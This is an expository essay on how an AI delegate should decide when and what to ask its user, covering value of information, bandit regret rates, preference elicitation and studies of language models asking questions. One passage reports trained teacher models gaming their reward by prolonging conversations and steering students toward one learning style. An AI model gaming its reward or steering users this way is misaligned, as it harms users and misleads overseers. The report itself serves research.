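Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described a version of this problem in a 1984 paper. According to *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000), they showed that the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero in a seemingly general model. Useful information must therefore bring increasing returns over some range. The invitation example is similar, but their theorem does not cover it. As *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* points out, they assumed a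 finite number of possible states, whereas an acceptance rate can take any value between 0 and 1.

The generality of the effect depends partly on how information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural measure gives diminishing returns everywhere, while another almost never does. For a delegate, it is sensible to measure information in questions, because those are what the user has to answer, and the flat stretches do occur under that measure.

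Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, found the same irregularity when picking the best of several alternatives with a limited number of measurements. When there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some than to measure them all equally. A delegate that can ask ten questions about thirty similar restaurants might learn more by concentrating on a few of them. In their problems, returns diminish once each alternative has been measured enough times. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, note that the irregularity complicates setting a budget for information, because the value of the budget's last unit doesn't show what a larger budget would bring.

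Free evidence can also make a question more valuable. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) shows, in a model, that people who know they will receive some information for free can find it worthwhile to buy a small amount more, even when buying that amount would otherwise never be worthwhile. The same happens in the invitation example. After one "accept", a further answer brings no later gain. But if the delegate will also learn the truth about another invitation without asking, the two together lower the later error rate from 1/3 to 3/10. A user's occasional complaints therefore usually make questions less necessary, but they can also make a worthless question useful.

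### Planning the whole sequence

Bayesian dynamic programming removes the problem by planning every question at once. It works backwards from the last decision. For each possible state of the user model, it compares the loss from never asking again with the expected loss from asking once more and then continuing optimally. In the invitation example, a state is just the number of "accept" and "decline" replies so far, so the calculation is short.

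| Policy | Expected loss over 100 invitations |
|---|---|
| Always ask | 60.0 |
| Never ask | 50.0 |
| One-step lookahead with reuse value (one question) | 33.6 |
| One question, then the two-step plan | 30.7 |
| Seven questions, then stop | 30.0 |
| Full dynamic programming | 28.5 |

The first question accounts for most of the improvement, and planning ahead saves about 5 more. Under the full plan, the delegate always asks at least three questions and stops if the first three replies are identical, which happens half the time under this prior. If the replies are mixed, it keeps asking until one reply leads by three or four. Later, a smaller lead is enough, because there are fewer invitations left for the answers to improve.

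*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that see the result of an action only if they ask, where each question reduces their total reward. The best strategy for such an agent is to ask all its questions at the start and then stop. If it skips a question, it has the same information at the next step and fewer steps left in which to use the answer, so the question can only have lost value. This argument assumes that every question reduces the reward by the same amount and that preferences are stable. The first assumption fails when interrupting a busy user is worse than asking later, so a delegate can reasonably hold a question until the user is free.

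Modelling real preferences takes more than two counts. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example in which every question seems worthless on its own. A system must choose one of seven actions for a user. Six are gambles, each leading to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and the seventh leads to a safe outcome worth about 0.75. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each, but the system doesn't know which two the user prefers.

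Suppose one answer reveals that the user likes a particular outcome. Two pairs are still possible, and the best gamble is worth 0.725 on average, slightly less than the safe action. A second answer can identify the pair, and the matching gamble is then worth 0.95. Boutilier compares his method with the one-step strategy in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000), which always picks the question with the highest immediate value of information. A system using that strategy asks nothing on this problem and takes the safe action.

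Boutilier's alternative treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the planner can't see the true state and works from probabilities over the possible states. The hidden state is the user's utility function. The actions are questions, each with its own penalty, and final decisions. The solution is a policy for every state of the user model, so it covers sequences of questions and allows for mistaken replies.

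The difficulty is computation. Boutilier's program took about 3.3 hours on a desktop computer of the time to prepare for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, after which it could choose each question in hundredths of a second. Its approximations were so loose that it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Even for simple yes-or-no results, Krueger and colleagues put the number of states on the order of *n* to the power 2*K*, for *n* decisions and *K* options. With 100 decisions, that is about 10⁸ states for two options and 10²⁰ for five. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) samples possible futures instead of calculating all of them.

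Boutilier's process also ends with a single decision, and he lists long-term interaction with a user whose preferences change as an open challenge. A delegate can still use his main idea with little extra effort by estimating the value of runs of two or three questions as well as single ones. Active Preference Acquisition values its questions one at a time, so it can fail in the way Boutilier's example shows.

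### Shortcuts from the bandit literature

The best-known exact solution for ordinary bandits is the Gittins index. It gives each slot machine a number that depends only on that machine's record, and the gambler always plays the machine with the highest number. The proof requires that every pull reveals its payout, that results from one machine give no information about another, and that later payouts are discounted at a constant rate. The first two conditions fail for a delegate with a silent user, because its actions reveal no payouts and a reply in favour of accepting is also evidence against declining. Krueger and colleagues add that no index of this type can be optimal when the agent must give up some reward to see results, because the choice between two options can depend on the value of a third.

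Thompson sampling is popular because it is simple. The delegate draws one acceptance rate at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that rate were true. This works well in an ordinary bandit problem because an uncertain option sometimes gets a favourable draw, the gambler tries it, and the result improves the next draw.

With a silent user, the random draws only add mistakes. After one "accept", a quarter of the draws fall below one half, so the delegate declines a quarter of the invitations and learns nothing from them. Its error rate rises from 1/3 to 5/12, which adds 8.25 to its loss over the remaining 99 invitations. Adding "ask" to the list of actions doesn't help, because the delegate never chooses it. At any acceptance rate it draws, the better of accepting and declining has an expected loss of at most 0.5, while asking loses 0.6. Some of Krueger and colleagues' algorithms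 keep random draws for choosing actions and use a separate rule to decide when to request feedback.

The knowledge gradient rule chooses the measurement expected to improve the final choice most. Its basic form looks only one measurement ahead, so it stops after one answer in the invitation example. A longer version avoids this problem by evaluating several consecutive measurements together. Krueger and colleagues used it for results that follow a bell curve, but they knew of no efficient way to calculate it for yes-or-no results.

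Information-directed sampling chooses the action, or random mixture of actions, with the smallest ratio of squared expected regret to expected information gain. Regret is the loss compared with someone who knows the user's acceptance rate. Acting without asking reveals nothing, so the rule mixes it with asking. In the invitation example, the delegate always asks the first question, then asks with a probability of 31% after one "accept", 9% after two in a row and 3% after three. This decline is sensible, but the rule does not account for how many invitations remain. A delegate that followed it would be as ready to ask at the last invitation, when the answer has no later use, as at the second.

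Krueger and colleagues propose a rule designed for paid feedback, which they call the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates how many questions in a row it would take to bring the second-best option level with the best. It keeps asking while the cost of that many questions is less than the regret it expects from stopping now, multiplied by an adjustable factor. With the factor set to 1 and a simple count of the contrary replies needed for a tie, the rule gives these results for the hundred invitations:

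| Replies so far | Contrary replies for a tie | Cost of asking for them | Expected regret from stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "accept" | 1 | 0.6 | 8.25 | Ask |
| 2 "accepts" | 2 | 1.2 | 3.06 | Ask |
| 3 "accepts" | 3 | 1.8 | 1.21 | Stop |

These are the same decisions that full dynamic programming makes, with a tiny fraction of the effort. The match is partly luck, since a factor of 1.5 would lead to a fourth question. In simulated bandits with 10,000 steps and query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best rival, but it performed more consistently across the two costs. It appeals for a delegate mainly because it accounts for the query cost of all the questions needed to change a decision, which one-step lookahead does not.

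### How quickly questions should thin out

A delegate may serve its user for thousands of decisions of many kinds, far too many to plan exactly, so theorists instead study how fast total regret grows with the number of decisions, *T*. They usually define regret as the learner's total loss, including any loss from getting feedback, minus the loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight, such as "always accept". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a classification of learning problems as trivial, easy, hard or hopeless, based on the best growth rate any learner can guarantee. The feedback cases fit into it as follows, with constants left out of the last column.

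| What the delegate can learn | Class | Growth of regret | For *T* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth after every decision | Easy | √T | 100 |
| The truth after only one of two actions | Easy | √T | 100 |
| The truth only when it pays to ask | Hard | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| Nothing, ever | Hopeless | T | 10,000 |

*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) gives more exact rates for two of the easy cases. With *K* options, regret grows as √(T ln K) if the learner sees every option's result, and as √(KT) if it sees only the result of the option it chose.

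One-sided feedback can be much better or worse than the table suggests when the user follows an exact rule. Raman and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes then stays constant, grows as √T or grows as T, depending on which rules are possible. If the user dislikes exactly one kind of event out of an unlimited number, a delegate that accepts everything finds the exception with a single mistake. If the user likes exactly one kind, a delegate that declines everything never finds it, and even the best learner's expected number of mistakes grows as √T.

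Paid feedback is harder than an ordinary bandit because of close choices, as Krueger and colleagues explain. Suppose one policy beats another by a small margin Δ per decision. It takes roughly 1/Δ² observations to tell which is better. In an ordinary bandit, each observation costs only the margin itself, for a total of 1/Δ. If each observation costs a fixed amount *C*, the total is C/Δ². A learner can also leave the matter unresolved, which loses at most ΔT. The worst margin is the one at which resolving the question and ignoring it are equally expensive:

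- In an ordinary bandit, 1/Δ = ΔT gives Δ = 1/√T and a regret of about √T.
- With paid feedback, C/Δ² = ΔT gives Δ = (C/T)^(1/3) and a regret of about C^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

The number of questions in the second case is 1/Δ², or about (T/C)^(2/3), where *T* is the number of decisions and *C* is the question cost. A delegate that serves its user for eight times as many decisions should therefore ask four times as many questions, which halves the rate per decision. Ignoring constants and setting *C* to 1 gives 100 questions in 1,000 decisions and 10,000 in a million, so the rate falls from 10% to 1%. Doubling the question cost reduces the number of questions by 37%.

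Seldin and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, proved this growth rate for a learner that can buy the result of any option at a fixed price. They also showed that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, report that Tucker and colleagues (2023) later found the same rate for a learner that can buy only the result of the action it took. That version is closer to a delegate that acts first and then asks whether the action was right.

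All of these worst-case rates hold for any pattern of results, even one designed to mislead the learner, but few users behave like that. Baudry and colleagues study a learner that sees the circumstances of each decision before acting. Their intended application is recommendation services whose users give a rating only if prompted and may find frequent prompts intrusive. Their algorithms keep the T^(2/3) guarantee in the worst case, but in a stable environment regret grows only about as fast as the logarithm of *T*. Going from 1,000 to a million decisions would then double the total number of questions, compared with a hundredfold increase at the worst-case rate.

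The logarithmic result holds only if every situation has one best action with a clear margin and the learner knows how often each situation occurs. The number of questions grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the margin. A user who accepts 90% of invitations gives a margin of 0.8, and one who accepts 55% gives a margin of 0.1, which takes about 64 times as many questions to detect. The extra questions are seldom worth the effort, since the wrong policy would lose only 0.1 per invitation. A delegate should often stop asking such a user while it is still unsure.

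A delegate whose user has a very low tolerance for interruptions might aim to ask the fewest questions that still lead to good decisions in the end. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) shows that a learner that sees outcomes only on request can drive its average regret per decision towards zero with a query rate of order (ln n)(ln ln n)²/n, where *n* is the number of decisions. Leaving out constants, this comes to about 26 questions in 1,000 decisions and 95 in a million. So few are enough because average regret only has to vanish eventually. It can do so very slowly, and the user bears the extra mistakes in the meantime.

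In these models an answer usually arrives too late to help with the current decision, whereas a delegate asks before it acts. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) models asking before acting. Its learner makes *T* decisions and can ask up to *k* times for the best action before choosing, much as a content-moderation platform can send some posts to human reviewers. If the learner gets feedback only from those questions, regret grows as the smaller of T/√k and T²/k². With 10,000 decisions and 1,000 questions, that is 100, compared with 316 if answers came only after the decision, again ignoring constants.

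The improvement begins only when *k* exceeds about T^(2/3), or 464 questions in this case. Russo and colleagues limit the number of questions but don't penalise each one. If each question carries a fixed penalty, the number that minimises regret plus the total penalty is still of the order of T^(2/3). Getting the answer in time to use it therefore makes each question more valuable but doesn't change how quickly questions should become less frequent.

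### Accurate predictions and good decisions

In active learning, a machine-learning algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. The aim is usually an accurate model, and a common method is to ask about the cases where the model is least certain. A delegate that used this method unchanged would ask some questions whose answers could never improve its decisions.

Suppose a user accepts exactly half of all evening invitations, for reasons the delegate can't observe, and the delegate already knows this rate. Its predictions are as uncertain as they can be, so a rule based on uncertainty would make it ask every time. Each answer gains 0.5 on the current invitation, but asking loses 0.6. The answer doesn't help with later invitations either, because the delegate already knows the rate and no number of questions will make individual evenings more predictable.

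A delegate can also learn new facts about its user that make no difference to its decisions. Boutilier points out that the user's feelings about an outcome are irrelevant to a decision if that outcome can't happen, and Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about unavoidable outcomes. If every itinerary for a trip includes the same connecting flight, the user's opinion of that flight can't affect which one to book. An algorithm designed to learn the user's preferences accurately, rather than to make a good booking, would still ask about it.

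Krueger and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments without human users. One was a corridor that ended in a fork, where only the two final positions were worth asking about because the agent had to pass through all the others. Algorithms that estimated the value of information for each position did better there because they skipped the unavoidable ones. In a simple chain of ten steps with a reward at the end, they did worse than methods that tuned a single number of queries per position. They chose better actions, but the penalties for their queries outweighed the benefit. When the penalty per query was high, never asking also performed remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues describe these experiments as limited. The value-based algorithms also asked relatively few of their questions in the early episodes, which is a fault in a delegate because early answers can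 improve the most decisions.

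## Choosing which question to ask

Once a delegate has decided that asking is worthwhile, it still has to choose a question. If the user is invited to a wine tasting on Thursday evening, the delegate could ask whether to accept, whether the user avoids evening events in general, or what put them off the last one. The answers differ in how many later decisions they affect and in how reliably they predict what the user will want.

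### What each kind of question reveals

| Question | Example | Where the answer applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on one case | "Shall I accept this wine tasting?" | This event and others like it | The delegate has to guess which events are alike |
| Comparison | "Nonstop, or $60 less with one change?" | Other choices with the same trade-off | The user may dislike both options |
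| General rule | "Do you avoid evening events?" | Every evening event | People break rules they have stated |
| Reason | "Was it the hour or the host?" | Cases that share the reason | The user may not know, or may not want to explain |
| Exception | "Which evening events do you enjoy?" | Cases where a known rule fails | The user remembers only some of them |

A rule covers the most cases, but only if the user describes their own behaviour accurately. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people which email addresses a website should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later approved one that ended in ".edu". In that task, GPT-4 predicted people's decisions slightly worse when given their written preferences than when given no information about them, although the difference may be noise.

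Suppose a delegate expects 40 evening invitations over the coming year, two each of 20 kinds, such as wine tastings and school concerts. The user would give both invitations of a kind the same answer. Half of all users decline 80% of the kinds, and the other half accept 80%. The delegate doesn't know which group its user belongs to, and each wrong choice loses one point. If it never asks, it is wrong half the time.

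- **Rule question.** If users describe themselves correctly, asking whether the user generally avoids evening events lowers the error rate from 0.5 to 0.2 on all 40 invitations. The gain is 40 × 0.3 = **12**.
- **Case question.** Asking about the wine tasting settles both tastings, for a gain of 1. The reply is also evidence about the other kinds, each of which the user will treat the same way with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That gains 0.18 on each of the other 38 invitations, for a total of **7.84**.

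The rule question is better if both questions burden the user equally. But if one user in five misdescribes themselves, the stated rule predicts each decision with only 68% accuracy, and its gain falls to 40 × 0.18 = 7.2. The case question is then better, because it gives equally good evidence about the user's general habits and also settles the tastings. The two questions are equally valuable when about 17% of users misdescribe themselves.

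A case question can also be worth more than a rule question when users know themselves perfectly. If the 40 invitations include 20 each of only two kinds, a case question gains 20 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.18 = 13.6, compared with 12 for the rule question. A delegate should therefore ask about a particular kind of event if it comes up very often, and about rules if the events are varied.

After a correct answer to the rule question, about four of the original 20 kinds will still be exceptions. Each exception the user names corrects two decisions, for a gain of 2. If the delegate instead asks about one kind at random, it finds an exception one time in five, for an expected gain of 0.4. A good follow-up to a rule is therefore to ask where it doesn't apply.

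Comparisons are most useful when the delegate has to choose between options. If a user pays $60 more to avoid changing planes, avoiding the change is worth at least $60 to them on that trip. The delegate can use this in many later bookings, but it can learn little from it about whether the user wants to travel at all.

Knowing why the user made a decision shows the delegate which other cases it applies to. If the user declined a wine tasting because it was too late in the evening, the delegate should be careful about accepting other late events, including ones that have nothing to do with wine. If the user declined because of the host, the delegate should also be careful about accepting that host's lunch invitations.

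### Expected information gain

Many systems choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which an answer would reduce uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by Shannon's entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all possible answers, where *p* is the probability of each answer. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

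**Expected information gain = entropy of the target now − expected entropy of the target after the answer**

The target is whatever the system wants to learn. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, calculate the same quantity in a second way, which is easier with a language model:

**Expected information gain = entropy of the answer now − average entropy of the answer if the target were known**

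In one example, a system plays a game in which it has to identify a celebrity. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97, which would fall to 0.17 if the system had already identified the person, so the information gain is 0.80. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as hard to predict, with an entropy of 0.89, but identifying the person would barely reduce it, so the gain is only 0.01. Subtracting the entropy that would remain after identification therefore excludes questions whose answers are unpredictable but reveal almost nothing about the target.

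A question's information gain depends heavily on the target, meaning what the delegate is trying to learn. Choudhury and colleagues point out that asking about a user's favourite ice cream has zero information gain if the target is their taste in films. But if the target is everything about the user, trivia can score well. Asking for a favourite colour yields 3 bits if there are eight equally likely answers, while asking whether the user prefers a window or aisle seat yields at most 1 bit. A delegate that books flights would therefore ask about the colour first if it maximised information gain about everything.

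Information gain can rank questions wrongly even when its target is sensible. With the 20 kinds of evening event, and the user's full list of verdicts as the target, the case question yields 1 bit and the rule question about 0.99 bits, so information gain ranks the case question slightly higher. Yet the rule is worth 12 and the case 7.84. Information gain measures how much of the whole list is still unknown, but the delegate's losses depend on how many invitations it gets wrong. For the same reason, a question about a one-off event scores the same as a question about a weekly event if the delegate is equally unsure about both events.

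The general method that Choudhury and colleagues build on allows any measure of usefulness in place of information. Using the expected utility of the delegate's coming decisions gives the value-of-information rule, and summing over future tasks adds the reuse value. A partial correction is to restrict the target to facts that affect decisions. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated fitness clients with 20 attributes, only five of which affect which exercise plan is best. They made the best plan the target, so learning about the other 15 attributes earns no reward unless it helps to predict the plan.

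Unlike one-step valuation, information gain can give a positive score to a question that helps only in combination with another. In Boutilier's example with seven actions, no single answer changed the decision, but two together did. The first answer still has positive information gain because it narrows down what the user likes. A delegate could therefore rank questions by their effect on decisions, and use information gain to find promising pairs when every question scores zero on its own.

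### How one answer spreads to other cases

In the worked example, the delegate applied one verdict to 19 other kinds of event with equal confidence. In practice, a reply about a wine tasting is better evidence about a beer festival than about a school concert. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can account for such differences. Its designer supplies a measure of similarity between cases, and each observation changes the predictions for similar cases the most.

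For example, suppose scores run from −1 (the user would certainly decline) to 1 (the user would certainly accept). Before any observations, the model predicts a score of 0 for every event, with a variance of 1. Observations have a noise variance of 0.25. After one event is observed with a score of 1, the prediction for any other event is its similarity to the observed event divided by 1.25. An event with a similarity of 0.8 gets a prediction of 0.64, and one with a similarity of 0.2 gets 0.16.

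*Lifelong Personalization via Gaussian Process Modeling for Long-Term HRI* also transfers evidence between tasks. Its robot plays a rhyming game and a spelling game with young children, using the same 74 words in both. A child who can find a rhyme for "dog" can probably find one for "frog", and a child who can spell "cat" can probably spell "car". When the robot switches games, it multiplies each word's old score by a weight based on how similarly that word relates to the rest of the vocabulary in the two games.

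The researchers tested this on simulated students over four sessions of 15 observations each, switching games between sessions. Evidence from the first game improved the robot's early predictions in the second, especially when it had few observations from the new game. This held whichever game came first. A personal delegate that already knows how its user weighs price against comfort in hotels could benefit in the same way when first asked to book restaurants.

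Transferred answers can also make a delegate too confident. In a standard Gaussian process, the remaining uncertainty depends on which cases the model has observed and how noisy the observations are, but not on the scores. Halving a borrowed score therefore makes the prediction more moderate but no less certain, so a delegate that used this method could stop asking about restaurants too soon. Treating evidence from another task as noisier would be safer.

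A delegate can ask a new user fewer questions by drawing on other users' answers. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier method, PReF, that represents each person's preferences as a weighted mix of shared components. The components come from many people's data, so the system only has to learn the new user's weights, which takes about ten questions. Another method, PAL, represents each user as a point in a shared space of preferences and needs only a few examples to place a new user.

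Knowing how similar users behave can raise the number of future events needed to justify a question. Suppose each user either always accepts or always declines a certain kind of event, and asking carries a loss of 0.6. If the delegate knows nothing about other users, each decision made without asking has an expected loss of 0.5, so asking is worthwhile if at least two events are coming. If 90% of similar users accept, the delegate can accept by default with an expected loss of 0.1 per event, so asking is worthwhile only if at least seven events are coming.

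Unusual users benefit least from this saving. Someone in the 10% who always decline would get an unwanted acceptance every time, and the delegate would be less likely to ask. Wan and colleagues describe a similar problem in training, where a model learns a policy that suits the majority and stops exploring what minorities want. The delegate should therefore use data from other users to form a starting belief that a few contrary replies can overturn.

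### Getting language models to ask better questions

The simplest method is to instruct a language model to ask. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes and then predict their answers to new cases. They call this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The model either invented cases for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open questions. Each of the 388 participants took part in one of three tasks: recommending articles, validating email addresses or judging when it is ethical to steal bread.

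On a measure that accounts for how quickly each method produced good predictions, GATE beat preferences that people wrote themselves in 7 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions beat written preferences in every task, though the result for moral judgements was not conclusive. Open questions did particularly well for articles. For email addresses, only invented cases gave a significant improvement over no information, which fits with people being poor at stating rules in a technical subject. Participants generally found judging cases or answering yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing out their preferences.

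Training can improve a model's questions further. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) generated ten short conversations for each combination of a task and an invented persona. Another model, which could see the persona, wrote an ideal response to the task. The researchers kept the conversation that made this ideal response most likely and trained the questioning model on it. After two rounds, the new model's responses beat the original's on 72% of tasks. Training on questions alone made the model worse at answering, so the researchers also trained it to respond after asking.

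Answers from the wrong persona also made the ideal response more likely as training went on, although much less than answers from the right one. Andukuri and colleagues attribute this to overlapping interests, which is further evidence that other users' answers contain some useful information. Their training method rewards only questions that improve the response to the current task, so it would not reward a question about airline seats during a hotel booking.

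Choudhury and colleagues leave the model unchanged and calculate information gain during the conversation. In their method, BED-LLM, the model generates possible targets, and the program discards any that contradict earlier answers. The model then generates several questions and predicts the answer to each question for every remaining target. The program selects the question with the highest expected information gain.

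They tested each part of the method on a game of Twenty Questions. The results below are for GPT-4o with 100 celebrities to identify.

| How the system chose its questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o wrote each question directly | 45% |
| GPT-4o picked the most informative question from a list | 50% |
| Information gain, without discarding contradicted targets | 52% |
| Least predictable answer | 64% |
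| Full method | 86% |

GPT-4o could suggest good questions but was poor at recognising the best one. Language models in ActiveWebPref were similarly poor at ranking unknown preferences by importance. GPT-4o also kept proposing people who did not fit earlier answers. A delegate should therefore check its conclusions about a user against the user's replies instead of relying on a language model to remember them.

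The improvement was smaller in a test closer to a delegate's work. The system asked simulated users five multiple-choice questions about films, then recommended ten films. The full method's recommendations were rated higher than those from direct prompting, most clearly when a different language model played the user. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer gave no improvement, probably because many questions about taste have unpredictable answers that reveal little.

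Wan and colleagues train a model to teach a simulated student, rewarding it each time the conversation makes the student's learning style easier to identify. A separate language model reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each style. When the reward was the increase in the probability of the correct style, the trained model won 75% of comparisons with an ordinary one on personalisation but only 40% on conversation quality. With a reward based on the logarithm of the probability, it won 74% and 57.5%. Another language model judged all of these comparisons.

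Other rewards produced worse behaviour. When the researchers rewarded the accuracy reached at each turn instead of the improvement, the teacher prolonged its conversations because longer ones earned more reward. When they rewarded certainty, whether correct or not, the teacher pushed students towards one learning style. In one conversation, it insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. A delegate trained to be confident about its user could likewise learn to ask leading questions.

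Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that adding a reward for improvement leaves the best policy unchanged and only makes it easier to learn. If the theorem applies here, their reward gives a model no incentive to ask about something that matters only in a later conversation.

Few of these studies measure whether an answer is useful later:

| Study | Who answered | Where the researchers measured the benefit |
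|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 388 people | New cases of the same task, straight after one session |
| Andukuri and colleagues | Simulated users | The same conversation |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Simulated users | The same conversation |
| Wan and colleagues | Simulated students | The same conversation |
| *Lifelong Personalization via Gaussian Process Modeling for Long-Term HRI* | Simulated students | Later sessions and a second game |
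| Wang and colleagues | Simulated users | Up to 20 tasks of different kinds |

Only one study here used real people, and it covered a single session. The two studies that track answers into later sessions or tasks used simulated users. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a stand-in for their participants. It imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral judgements, so simulated results may be less reliable for personal values than for everyday tastes.

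*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2025) proposes a test that would suit a delegate better. A shopping assistant interviews a simulated user for five turns. The user then returns in a second session for a related task, which shows whether the assistant kept and applied the answers. This matters because, as Wang and colleagues note, language models often failed on earlier benchmarks to follow preferences a user had already expressed.

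### Grouping questions and making them useful to the user

Part of a question's burden on the user is the interruption, and a delegate can interrupt once for several questions by sending them together. Suppose the interruption accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 burden and the effort of answering accounts for 0.2. Three separate questions then total 1.8, while three in one message total 1.0. After the rule about evening events, a question about one more kind of event gained only 0.4. That isn't enough to justify a new interruption, but it is enough to justify adding the question to a message the delegate is already sending.

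When a delegate groups its questions, it has to choose them all before it hears any answers. If the user never goes out in the evening, a list of questions about concerts and dinners wastes their time. Grouping works best for questions worth asking whatever the other answers are, or for a rule and its exceptions, such as "Do you generally avoid evening events, and are there any you'd still want to hear about?"

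Users also differ in how much they want confirmations grouped. In *PrefIx* (2026), which covers how agents adapt to such preferences, some simulated users want to confirm every action, some want one confirmation for a group of related actions, and some want no confirmations. A delegate can start by grouping confirmations for minor actions and learn from the user's response.

Another way to reduce the burden on the user is to ask about a task they are already discussing. Active Preference Acquisition places its questions among tasks that the agent could complete without them. When the user turns down the wine tasting, a delegate could likewise ask whether the problem was the hour or the host. The user has just thought about the event, so the reason should be easier to give than a month later. Asking for a broad rule is riskier at that moment, because someone who is tired after a long week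 may say they never want to go out again.

The best questions help the user even if the delegate learns little from them. Lee, Meyer and Gurevych (2020), in *Empowering Active Learning to Jointly Optimize System and User Demands*, studied this in a language-learning program that chose fill-in-the-gap exercises. The usual active-learning rule would pick the exercises whose difficulty the program was least able to predict, but students needed exercises at their own level. The researchers scored each exercise by a weighted average of the two aims:

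**Score = (1 − λ) × suitability for the student + λ × the program's uncertainty**

The program was tested on simulated students based on 3,408 sets of real answers. One type of student improved, had a setback and then recovered. For these students, the program's exercises were off by an average of 1.35 levels on a five-level scale when it considered only its uncertainty. The error was 0.93 with the weight λ fixed at 0.5, and 0.48 when λ started at 1 and fell with the square root of the number of exercises. The program also predicted difficulty slightly more accurately with the falling weight (34.7%) than when it considered only uncertainty (33.1%). Both figures are low for a choice between four difficulty levels, so the clearer benefit was to the students.

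A delegate could apply the same idea to a restaurant booking by offering two places the user would probably enjoy, one quiet and one lively. The user gets a usable shortlist, and the delegate learns something about their tolerance for noise from the choice. Early on, the delegate could make the options more different, as long as both are acceptable.

Showing real options can also help users who don't yet know what they want. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people form preferences as well as report them. In one simulated conversation, GPT-5.2 asked a shopper 20 questions about a dress before showing any products. The shopper could answer only some of them, and several were repeats, including one about pockets. When the model finally described dresses in detail, the shopper discovered new features to care about, and the model found the right dress on the last turn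 allowed.

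## Learning how many questions a user will tolerate

We can assume a penalty of 0.15 for asking the airline-seat question, but the true penalty is hard to measure. It varies between users and, for the same user, between a quiet evening and the middle of a meeting. A delegate therefore has to learn its user's question tolerance, which is how many questions the user will accept, of what kind and at what moments, before ignoring the delegate, restricting it or no longer using it.

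### What a question takes from the user

Questions can burden a user through effort, interruption and disclosure, and a poor question can also reduce the user's confidence in the delegate. A user who is asked about seats after saying they never fly will probably read the next question less carefully. The effort depends mostly on the question. "Window or aisle?" takes a second to answer, while a question about the year's travel budget may require the user to check a spreadsheet.

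The table shows how the four parts might add up. The figures are only illustrative, though the interruption in the meeting counts eight times as much as one in a quiet moment, the ratio Kapoor and Horvitz assumed for busy and free users.

| Part of the cost | Seat question, quiet moment | Seat question, in a meeting | Seat question, fourth question that day | Medical question, quiet moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
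| Effort | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Interruption | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Disclosure | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Loss of confidence | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

In a meeting, the seat question therefore needs more than 10 later flights to justify it, instead of more than 3.

Psychologists have studied interruption more than the other parts of this problem. In *Intelligent Notification Systems*, Mehrotra and Musolesi (2017) review experiments in which interruptions slowed people down and caused more errors in complex computer tasks than in simple ones. People also felt less disrupted by interruptions that were highly relevant to what they were doing, which supports asking about seats while the user is planning a trip. Users tolerate a lot of disruption to avoid missing something important, but a stream of badly timed notifications can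 lead them to uninstall an app.

A question can also raise the user's confidence in the delegate. Asking about a real ambiguity shows the user that the delegate has understood the task, and may make them more willing to answer the next question.

### From office alerts to personal models

Researchers began pricing interruptions because of email. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a 1999 conference paper posted online later, describe software that decides whether to announce a new message. It can't observe the user's attention directly, so it estimates the probability of states such as writing, travelling or sitting in a meeting. Its evidence includes the calendar, the time of day, sounds in the office and activity on the computer. The cost of an alert is then an average:

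**Expected cost of alerting = sum over states of (probability of the state × cost of an alert in that state)**

If there is a 30% chance that the user is in a meeting, the expected cost of the seat question is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.255.

The other half of their calculation is the value of reaching the user sooner. People check their messages eventually without an alert, so an alert is worth only the loss it prevents between now and the next check. Suppose it is noon and the user will next check the delegate's messages in six hours. If the fare is stable until tomorrow, interrupting now gains nothing. If waiting loses 0.05 an hour, the delegate should interrupt, because asking now prevents a loss of 0.30, which is more than 0.255.

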